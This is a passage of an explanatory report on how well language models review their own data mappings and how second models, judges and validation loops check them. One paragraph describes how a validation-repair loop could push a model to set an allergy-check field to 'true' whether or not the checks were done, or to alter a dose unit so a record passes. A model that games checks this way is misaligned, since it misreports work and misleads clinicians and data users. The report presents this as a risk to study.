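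In college-level materials science, by contrast, checking a solution takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) had five models without extended reasoning review their answers to such questions. The reviews improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something correct and then changed it. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 points on hard ones. This is consistent with the formula, because the models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions.

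Data mapping contains both kinds of problem. It is easy to check whether "Stage II" is on GDC's list of permitted values, or whether two source columns have been mapped to the same target field. It is much harder to tell whether a column called Age holds the age at diagnosis or the age at onset, and rereading the column name doesn't help. Self-review is likely to do best on the easy checks, but ordinary software can do many of those without the risk of criticizing a correct mapping. The remaining mappings are more like the materials science questions.

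### Instructions and lists of options

The wording of the review prompt affects both the recovery rate and the corruption rate. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same initial answers on BoolQ. The neutral instruction asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two instructions pushed the model towards keeping its answer and two towards changing it. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but it fell least with the neutral one. Stronger instructions to change an answer increased recoveries, but they increased corruptions more.

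The request in the Harmonia demonstration, "Fix any results that don't look correct", implies that some results are wrong. That was true in this case, and the agent found "roots". In a table where every match is right, the same request could lead the model to look for errors until it invents one. It would be safer to have the model identify a specific contradiction with the column's values or documentation before changing anything, and to tell it that making no changes is acceptable. Zhang's experiment suggests that wording alone won't remove the risk, since even the cautious prompts lowered average accuracy.

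A review in which the model rewrites most of its mappings is a warning sign. In a word game where the model gives a one-word clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting.

The decision also depends on whether the model picks from a list or writes a new answer. Choosing among ten candidate fields is in effect a multiple-choice question, while writing a code from memory is an open one. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using the same questions and six small to mid-sized models. With fixed options, the models rarely changed their answers, so right answers stayed right but wrong ones seldom improved. With open answers, the models made many useful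 changes in the first round or two, then increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

This suggests that reviewing choices from a candidate list is fairly safe but not very productive. The evidence is inconsistent, though, because GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which also has fixed options. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question, so a prompt that casts doubt on the first choice can push the model towards one of them. GDC's many similar fields could have the same effect. Reviewing the list also can't find the right field if it isn't among the candidates.

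### Evidence from tables and product data

Most of these experiments use reasoning problems and general questions, so they are indirect evidence about mapping. Two studies from the University of Mannheim provide more direct evidence. Both used GPT-4o, and one also tested three smaller models.

In *Evaluating Knowledge Generation and Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Column Type Annotation*, Korini and Bizer (2025) had models label table columns with terms from a fixed vocabulary. This is close to schema matching, except that they hid the column names, so the models had to rely on the values. In a second prompt, they told the model to act as a reviewer, explain whether each label was right and correct any that were wrong.

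The tests covered four models, three datasets and three kinds of prompt, for a total of 36 combinations. The review lowered the score in 20 of them. The losses were largest for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which dropped by as much as 16.5 points. GPT-4o improved in five of its nine combinations, with changes ranging from a gain of 3.4 points to a loss of 5.5. These are net changes, so they don't show how many correct labels the review made wrong.

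The other study, *Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction* (Brinkmann and Bizer, 2025), does give those counts. In it, GPT-4o extracted details such as brand and pack size from product descriptions and then checked them. On one dataset, the model changed 165 values when given no examples.

| Result of the change | Share of the 165 changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
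| Wrong value made right | 19% | "11.3 Oz Boxes" became "11.3 Oz" |
| Right value made wrong | 16% | "1 Unit" became "n/a" |
| Wrong value replaced by another wrong value | 64% | "Soda/Detergent" became "Laundry Soda" |

The review changed 165 values, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall score rose by an insignificant 0.4 points. Anyone who saw only that score could miss how much the review had changed.

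The accuracy formula ignores changes from one wrong value to another, but these can matter to whoever checks the data later. "Laundry Soda" looks more like a real product type than "Soda/Detergent" does, so the revised error may be harder to notice. A change can also bring a wrong answer closer to the right one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives an example from ICD-10, the classification that hospitals use for diagnoses. The right code was for an unspecified abnormal finding in blood chemistry. The model first chose the code for an abnormal level of lead, and a verification step replaced it with one for an unspecified substance in the blood, which is still wrong but doesn't suggest lead poisoning.

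Both Mannheim studies found methods that worked better than self-review. Brinkmann and Bizer raised GPT-4o's score from 68.8 to 72.2 by adding short definitions of the attributes to the first prompt, and to 78.6 by adding worked examples instead. On one of the column datasets, Korini and Bizer raised GPT-4o's score from 80.9 to 85.4 with definitions that the model had rewritten after seeing its errors on practice data, compared with 81.6 for a plain self-review. Rewriting definitions requires some columns with known answers, and it didn't help in the product study, apparently because the new definitions fitted the practice examples too closely. Still, a team with a few hundred expert mappings would probably gain more from putting some of them in the first prompt than from adding a review.

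GPT-4o is now old, and even the newest models in these experiments, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are behind those a team would probably choose today. Better models make fewer errors for a review to correct, but they may also change fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected only about 9% of its wrong answers, a much lower rate than the small Llama model's on GSM8K, but it spoiled only about 0.5% of its right ones. Its initial accuracy of 81% was below the resulting break-even point of about 95%, so the review improved its accuracy slightly.

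Models with similar initial accuracy can also respond differently to review, so a good initial score doesn't predict how well a model will review its work. In Zhang's study, Mixtral-8x22B and Yi-1.5-34B both started at about 89% on BoolQ. After revision, Mixtral's score was almost unchanged, but Yi's had fallen by more than four points.

### Keeping, revising or gating

A team can keep every first answer, accept every revision or revise selectively. Selective revision needs a gate, a rule that uses the first answer to decide whether to ask for a second. Zhang built gates by training small statistical models on questions with known answers. The gates used signals such as the language model's confidence and whether its answer was in the right format.

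| Model and benchmark | Always keep | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Always keeping the first answer, always revising it, and using a gate to decide each fall short in some cases. On BoolQ, the gate kept many of Qwen2.5-7B's useful revisions and blocked many harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the gain came from revising rather than from the gate. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate missed an improvement of more than 27 points. Comparing a gate only with the first answers would hide this kind of failure, so a test should include the scores for both always keeping and always revising.

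Zhang also used a procedure to choose one of the three options for each model and benchmark. It chose the gate for 24 of the 28 models on BoolQ, but more often chose a fixed rule on GSM8K. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen option did worse than keeping the first answers. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions separate from its training questions. These results are better evidence that gating can work than of how much it helps.

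A team can decide whether to allow revision by testing it on a sample that experts have already mapped, saving the model's answers from before and after, and counting how many wrong mappings it corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong. The sample should be about as difficult as the real data, because a sample of hard cases would lower the initial accuracy and make revision look better than it is. The team should repeat the test if it changes the model or the prompt.

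Small samples can reliably detect only large differences. With 200 mappings, an initial accuracy of 90% and the rates from the invented example, the team should expect about seven recoveries and nine corruptions, and chance could easily make the recoveries outnumber the corruptions. Even with BoolQ's 3,270 questions, Zhang's estimate of the loss for the larger Llama model ranges from 0.1 to 2.1 points. If the sample shows no clear gain, keeping the first answers is the sensible default. A review also costs money. In the product study, it multiplied the text the model processed by about 2.6 when the prompt had no examples.

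Some teams may want to count a corruption as worse than a missed repair. A person reading the table would probably have caught the match to "roots" anyway, so the model's repair saves time but may not change the final data. That person is much less likely to notice when the model changes a correct mapping to a plausible neighbour. If each corruption counts double, the break-even accuracy in the invented example falls from 87.5% to about 78%.

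A team can also have the model propose revisions and let a person decide which to apply. In the example where 900 of 1,000 mappings start out correct, the model proposes 35 repairs, 45 harmful changes, and some changes from one wrong answer to another. Accepting them all leaves 890 correct mappings. A person who checked only the proposed changes, and judged each one correctly, would end up with at least 935. This takes far less reading than checking all 1,000 mappings, but it would miss errors in the mappings the model left unchanged.

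## Choosing who checks: the same model, a fresh session or another model

A different checker might notice some of the errors that a model misses when it reviews its own mappings. The simplest option is to show the mappings to the same model in a new session, and the next simplest is to ask a different model. There is little evidence that a new session helps. The evidence for using a different model is stronger, but different models make many of the same mistakes.

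### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

To correct a mapping, a model has to notice an error, locate it and produce a better answer. A model that is bad at noticing errors can still be good at repairing them, because it can judge whether a match looks right just by comparing two names, whereas looking for a replacement makes it consider alternatives. In the Harmonia demonstration, the agent kept the wrong match for Tumor_Size_cm, but once the user objected, it found a better field with a single lookup.

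In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. They asked five models to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right. The researchers then told PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, where each mistake was and had it redo the work from that step. Depending on the task, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers and changed 0% to 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. Redoing the work from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

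Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 school maths problems each and tested them on the ones they got wrong. Li first asked each model whether the solution contained an error, then separately asked it to check the solution and correct any errors.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
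| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it flagged. Li suggests it may have fixed some by solving the problem again, without recognising the original mistake. If the model could revise only the answers it had flagged, it would repair at most 15 of the 148 errors.

GPT-3.5 flagged most of its errors but repaired few of them. The high flagging rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. More intensive checking can lead models to flag correct work. When Tyen and colleagues asked about each step separately instead of the whole solution, the models reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. The same could happen if a team asks about each mapping in a separate prompt.

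### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also overlook an error because the error is in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's answer. When the error was in the answer, it was presented as if the model had written it, and the model continued from there. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when it was in its own answer.

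Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the easiest questions, which it could clearly answer, it corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own answer.

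Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the easiest questions, the open-weight models' accuracy rose from 49.9% to 95.7%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example conversations used in training, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Most leading models now reason this way, so the blind spot is probably much smaller in current systems.

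The 64.5% also doesn't measure how often models fail to correct their real mistakes. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, so moving an error out of the model's answer leaves most real errors in place. The experiment also can't show how many right answers a model would change after "Wait", because every test item contained an error. This matters in a mapping process, where "Wait" would follow right mappings too.

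A team can still easily control where a mapping appears in the conversation. Harmonia's model receives matches from match_schema as tool output, so the blind spot may matter less for those than for mappings the model writes itself. A team can get a similar effect by copying the model's mappings into a new message as a table to review.

### Moving the review to a fresh session

A new session removes the conversation that produced the work, including the model's reasons for its choices. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways, running each three times. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

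| Type of review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The only alternative that the fresh session clearly beat was the second review in the same session. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, but Song later found that this came from the first run, where the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also excluded one run of the same-session review because there was no way to confirm that its findings were the model's unedited output.

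The model also reviewed the Korean work in English in the fresh sessions but in Korean in the original ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The software matched findings to planted errors by comparing the findings with Korean text, so it may have undercounted the English ones. It also counted real defects that nobody had planted as false findings. The results support starting a new session for a second review, but they don't show that a fresh review is better than a single review in the original session.

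A fresh session can also lack information that the reviewer needs. If the user has explained that Country means country of birth, the new session needs that explanation too. A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the column names, sample values, documentation and the user's decisions, but not the first session's arguments for each match. Song's results don't settle whether this is best. Reviews that included the original request scored lower than those without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

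### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to repair

In Li's test, DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate model and corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li explains this with an "error depth hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them come from misunderstanding the problem and are harder to repair. In mapping, a mistyped digit in a code would be a shallow error, while taking Age to mean age at onset would be a deeper one.

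The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true correction rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. Li also had the models classify their own errors. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its errors as calculation slips, compared with 22% for DeepSeek. Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit the pattern, because it classified 63% of its errors as the deeper kind and still corrected the largest share.

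Other results do suggest that strong models gain little from reviewing their own answers. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired few of its errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found almost no benefit from self-checking in the strongest families. They suggest another explanation, that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

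Under either explanation, asking the first model to reread its mappings becomes less useful as that model improves, and the remaining errors are more likely to need new evidence or a different checker.

### What a second model adds

Lu and colleagues had models judge answers from themselves, from other models in the same family and from models in other families. Checking across families helped most and self-checking helped least. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often the checker accepted wrong answers.

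The benefit of a checker can be measured as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right to begin with. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 mappings right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 855 right mappings and 40 wrong ones, so 95.5% of the accepted mappings are right, a gain of 5.5 points. If a checker more similar to the model accepts the same share of right mappings but 80% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 1.4 points. The rejected mappings still need a new answer, from a model or a person.

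As with self-correction, the gains were larger for logic and maths than for questions of fact, and choosing a SNOMED CT code is often a question of fact. A second model is most likely to help with these mappings if it has information that the first one lacks.

In the follow-up *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). These figures come from some of the better runs, and across all combinations of runs the mixed pair found 45% to 57% of the errors and the Claude pair 30% to 43%.

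This result may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and that difference could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A team choosing a second model should therefore consider how well it reviews as well as which company made it.

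A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song estimates that about 9% of the outside models' false findings came from gaps in those models' knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist. In concept mapping, a reviewing model could reject a valid code that the publisher added to the vocabulary after the model was trained. Looking up the code in the current vocabulary would settle the question better than asking a third model.

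### When two models make the same mistake

The value of a second model depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with the first model's. Suppose models A and B separately map the same 1,000 items, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, B will be wrong on 10% of the items A gets wrong, so both will be wrong on 10 items, or 1% of the total. If B is wrong on half of those items instead, both will be wrong on 50, or 5%.

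Two models can both be wrong on an item and still disagree, if they choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Song, compared more than 350 models. It found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The table uses that rate.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
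| Both models right | 810 | 850 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 30 |
| Items on which the models disagree | 184 | 120 |
| Error rate where they agree | 0.7% | 3.4% |

When the models share half their errors, they disagree less often, so a team that reviews only disagreements has less to read. The process seems to work better, but five times as many errors go undetected. High agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that their mappings are right.

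A disagreement doesn't show which model is right, either. In the last column, A is right in 50 of the 120 disagreements, B is right in 50 and neither is right in 20. Taking B's answer every time would leave accuracy at 90%. Disagreements are useful because they identify which items need a lookup or human review.

Published measurements suggest that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between accurate models. A team that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail on the same items.

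*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, an even higher rate. At that rate, about 44 errors would pass in the last column of the table instead of 30. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a popular wrong one. The same could happen when several models choose a GDC field from the same list of candidates.

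The overlap extends to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. For human forecasters, the usual figure is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper. Two experts who map the same columns might therefore check each other better than two models would, though forecasting is a very different task from data mapping.

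None of these figures comes from data mapping, so a team should measure the overlap on its own data. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses two measures that work for any labelling task. The first divides the number of items that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. In the example, this would be 10 / 190, or about 5%, for the independent errors and 50 / 150, or 33%, for the overlapping ones. The second is how often the models gave the same wrong label when both were wrong. Both measures need a sample that experts have already mapped, and a small sample gives only rough results.

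### Judges that favour answers like their own

A second model can map each item from scratch, as in the example, or judge the first model's answer. Judging is usually cheaper, but many models overrate some answers because those answers resemble their own.

*Play Favorites* (2025) measured how much models favour their own answers after allowing for the quality of those answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality could explain, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than their quality warranted. *UDA* (2025) found a wider spread on one benchmark, from judges that underrated their own answers by 38% to one that overrated them by 90%.

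The preference can also be small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges chose feedback written by smaller models from their own family with how often other judges chose it. Gemma judges chose their own family's feedback 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, and Llama judges 2.6 points more often, but Qwen judges chose theirs 2.8 points less often. Some apparent favouritism may be justified, because a simple comparison of scores can confuse bias with a real difference in quality (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026).

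Most of this research concerns longer text, where a judge might recognise a familiar style. A SNOMED CT code has no style, so this kind of preference may be weaker in mapping. But Lu and colleagues asked models only whether answers were correct, and similar models still accepted more of each other's mistakes. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution, but results vary too much between judges for it to be a guarantee.

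If the second model maps the items without seeing the first model's answers, it avoids this bias and can't simply agree with them. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a "worker" produced an answer, and a "verifier" and a "director" then reviewed it. The reviewers could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them, which suggests that three agents that read each other's conclusions may add little more than one.

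### Multiple models and agents in mapping systems

*RELRaE* (Hannah, de Berardinis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a judge from another model family. The system labels the relationships between parts of a laboratory data schema, such as "hasBarcode" for the link between a sample and its barcode. This task is closely related to schema matching. Simple rules produce a first label, GPT-4o revises it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rates the result on a five-point scale from "No" to "Yes". If the rating is below "Likely", the system goes back to the label from the rules. This safeguard is useful because a rejected revision can't introduce a new error.

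The judge's accuracy is much less certain. When Hannah and colleagues counted only "Likely" and "Yes" as acceptance, as the system does, a domain expert agreed with Gemini 41.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.3% when they also counted "Possible". But under that looser rule, 95% of the improved labels were acceptable, so a judge that almost never objected would also score well. The team chose a judge from a different model family to reduce bias but didn't compare Gemini with a GPT-4o judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how much using a different family helped.

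*BDIViz in Action* describes an assistant made up of several agents. A supervisor passes each request to a specialist, with separate agents for finding more candidate fields, accepting or rejecting matches, rerunning the matching algorithms and mapping values. When the user selects a doubtful match, the assistant assesses it on several grounds, including names, values and past mappings, and then gives an overall diagnosis. Dividing the work this way makes the tool easier to use, but it isn't independent checking, and no agent is assigned to argue against a match.

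An adversarial reviewer would have to argue against every proposed match. For Tumor_Size_cm, it would have to make the best case for a field other than tumour depth, which would probably have led it to the largest-dimension field. It would also argue against correct matches, sometimes convincingly. Zhang's experiment showed the risk of pushing a model towards changes, so an adversarial reviewer is safer if it can only raise objections and a lookup or a person decides whether to change the mapping. A fair test would compare it with a neutral reviewer given the same information and number of calls, and count both the errors each one finds and the correct mappings it challenges.

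## Checking mappings against vocabularies, schemas and source records

Software is better than a second model at some checks on a mapping, such as whether a code exists or a field accepts a value, and it gives the same answer every time. These checks catch many of the errors that models make, but they miss any wrong mapping that follows the rules of the target vocabulary or schema.

### What each check can establish

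The table lists five checks in order of how much they can establish, with errors like those in the cancer and crystal data.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The code exists | An invented code | "Carcinosarcoma" mapped to a condition of the gullet |
| The field permits the code | A gullet condition in a field for tumour stage | "II" mapped to "Stage III" |
| The value has the right type | "64 years" in a field for whole numbers | An age of 64 days for a patient aged 64 |
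| The transformation runs | A script that refers to a missing column | A script that changes the unit label without converting the number |
| The meaning agrees with the source documentation | Any of the errors above, if the documentation covers them | A mistake in the documentation itself |

When a vocabulary is hierarchical, a field often accepts only codes from one branch. A field for procedures, for example, might accept any code under "procedure" and reject codes for diseases.

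The stage error in the BDI-Kit tutorial passes the first four checks because they use only the target's rules, which accept any stage for any patient. To find the error, someone has to look at the original record, which gives stage II.

That comparison is easy when the source value is clear, but much harder for a column like Country, where the answer may be in a study protocol or may not be recorded anywhere.

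### Codes that exist but mean something else

Models often invent codes when they write them from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Between 11% and 19% of the codes weren't in the current US edition. The models had the most trouble with abbreviations for blood tests.

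Software can easily catch most of these errors. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is calculated from the others, and it was wrong in nearly all the invented codes. Other codes were harder to catch because they were real but retired, or came from editions maintained by the UK's National Health Service or the US healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. A team should therefore check codes against the edition it uses.

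Searching the vocabulary first almost eliminated nonexistent codes. When the models had to choose from five candidates from the search, GPT-5.2 produced none and the two Claude models produced one each. But the codes were still often wrong. On a score that requires the right code on the right words, Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 9.0% to 14.6%. In a separate test without the search, the models received the exact phrases to code, and only 35% to 52% of the codes that did exist matched the reference.

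Those accuracy figures are probably too low. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells coding software, and they used that software to produce much of the reference standard, so some disagreements may be differences of style. The figures for nonexistent codes don't depend on the reference standard.

A code can exist in a vocabulary but have a meaning far from the right one. In one example, the term was "MCV", which on a blood test is the average size of the red blood cells. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a LOINC code despite being instructed to use SNOMED CT. One such code was correct for MCV, but another was for the largest dimension of a tumour. A check that only confirmed the code was in LOINC would accept both.

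A vocabulary's own links between codes can also lose meaning. OMOP, a common format for hospital research data, has official links from other vocabularies' codes to its standard ones. In *Improving VSAC to OMOP Mapping Using LLM Assisted Curation*, Barrett, Liu and colleagues found one from "Type 1 diabetes mellitus with periodontal disease" to just "Periodontal disease". A search for diabetic patients would miss people mapped this way unless another code records their diabetes.

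Whether a loss of detail counts as an error can be a matter of judgement. Another link mapped "Uncontrolled type 1 diabetes mellitus" to "Type 1 diabetes mellitus". The human reviewers called the two equivalent, but GPT-4o called the second term broader. Dropping "uncontrolled" doesn't affect a count of diabetic patients, but a study of how well they manage their blood sugar would need that detail.

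More elaborate rules don't necessarily solve this. An ontology is a vocabulary with formal rules about how its terms relate, and checks based on one can both raise false alarms and miss errors. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), the expert-made ontologies caught none of the changes in meaning that the researchers introduced.

### Repair loops that test only validity

Some systems send validation errors back to the model and ask it to try again. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) tested this on three small open-weight models, which wrote structured records for 320 invented clinical cases. Software checked each record's fields, formats and permitted values, then listed any violations for the model to fix. The share of records that passed rose from 89% to 99%, and no record that passed at first failed later.

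This is a good way to repair notation. Nearly all the violations were formatting problems, such as "BD" instead of "BID" (both mean twice a day) or "CPT_74140" instead of "74140". But the software tested only whether a code had the right pattern, so it would accept a nonexistent code in the right format. Shen also didn't assess whether the contents were clinically correct.

A loop like this can also push a model towards a false answer. One record never passed because it gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which wasn't on the list of permitted units. If the model had changed the unit to "mg", the record would have passed with the wrong dose. The rules also required "true" in the fields that record whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions. If a model wrote "false", it would get an error message, and the record would pass only if the model changed the value to "true", whether or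 not anyone had done the checks.

LabBridge, the agent in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, also checks that each LOINC code exists. If a code fails, the model gets a message such as "format violation" or "code not in ontology" and tries again, up to five times. If the code still fails, the item goes to an expert.

LabBridge's validation loop, which checks a code after the model chooses it, added little accuracy. The search that supplies candidate codes beforehand added far more. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent got 90% of codes right on both its Chinese and its English dataset. Removing the validation loop left it at 88% on the Chinese dataset and 90% on the English one, and no model lost more than about three percentage points from this change. Removing the search instead cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy to 19% on the Chinese dataset and 7% on the English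 one.

LabBridge's loop can't catch a code that is valid but has the wrong meaning. In one case, a translation tool turned the Chinese term for mucus threads in urine into "Mucilaginous proteinuria", and the model then chose the LOINC code for protein in urine. The code passed the loop's checks because it exists and belongs to a urine test. The developers acknowledge that the loop checks only structure and isn't clinically meaningful self-correction.

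Accuracy also depends on the length of the candidate list. LabBridge reached 90% accuracy when it chose from 1,487 commonly ordered tests. With all 104,054 LOINC codes, accuracy fell to 41% on the Chinese dataset and 39% on the English one. Near-duplicates of the reference code may explain some of the drop. Confirming that a code exists is equally easy with either list. A model choosing from a short list needs a "no match" option for tests that aren't on it.

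People also found this task difficult. The two medical graduate students who made the reference mappings agreed on only 63.4% of them, and a senior physician settled the rest. Most disputes were about specimen types, such as serum or plasma. A lookup can't settle these disputes if the local test name doesn't include the specimen.

### Transformations that run and produce wrong data

A script that runs without errors gives even less assurance about meaning. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined tests in which an agent loads data from several sources and writes code to produce specified tables. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent loaded the data in 96 of 100 tasks but failed the transformation stage in 87 of those. A required table was missing in only six of the 87. In the other 81, the code produced tables with wrong values in some columns.

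Of 660 mismatched columns, the researchers attributed 442 to the agent and 218 to the benchmark. The agent read "winnings" as the number of races won instead of points earned, for example. It also lost valid rows or added spurious ones when combining tables, which affected 157 columns. Comparing row counts before and after combining the tables would probably have caught some of these errors.

One of the benchmark's faults was a growth rate column whose description didn't specify whether to write the rate as a fraction or a percentage. The agent produced 0.0441 and the reference had 4.41, which are the same rate. These tasks test data pipelines rather than vocabulary mappings, but a mapping script can go wrong in the same ways.

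### Giving the model the standard while it works

The most detailed evidence on lookups comes from Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent*. Their agent, ARMS, converts old descriptions of experiments to a current standard. The descriptions come from HuBMAP, a US-funded project to map the human body cell by cell, and record details such as the tissue, instrument and chemical kit.

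ARMS starts by fetching a template that defines each target field and the values it can hold. It searches the old record for information that belongs in each field, comparing descriptions and values as well as names. It then checks the unused source fields for missed matches. If a field takes its values from a vocabulary, the agent must search BioPortal, an online collection of more than 1,200 biomedical vocabularies, and choose from the results. In one example, the old record listed the instrument as "NovaSeq", which matched several models. The agent chose "NovaSeq 6000" because another field listed a kit for that machine.

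The researchers tested ARMS on 839 records that a biologist had already converted by hand, covering 12 types of experiment. For comparison, they gave the same model, GPT-5.6-Terra, similar instructions but no tools. This baseline received the names of the target fields and vocabularies and had to supply the terms from memory. They also tested each tool alone.

Precision here is the share of values the model filled in that exactly match the biologist's. Recall is the share of the biologist's values that the model reproduced. The table separates vocabulary-bound fields, whose values must come from a vocabulary, from all others.

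| What the model could use | Vocabulary-bound fields: precision | Vocabulary-bound fields: recall | Other fields: precision | Other fields: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of fields and vocabularies | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Full template | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Vocabulary search | 0.80 | 0.57 | Little change | Little change |
| Both (ARMS) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The template alone accounts for the whole gain on fields not bound to a vocabulary. These fields need a description of what belongs in them and how to write it, which the vocabulary search doesn't provide. Vocabulary-bound fields need both the template and the search. With search alone, the model usually found an acceptable term when it filled in a field, but it still missed many values, probably because it had only the field's name to go on.

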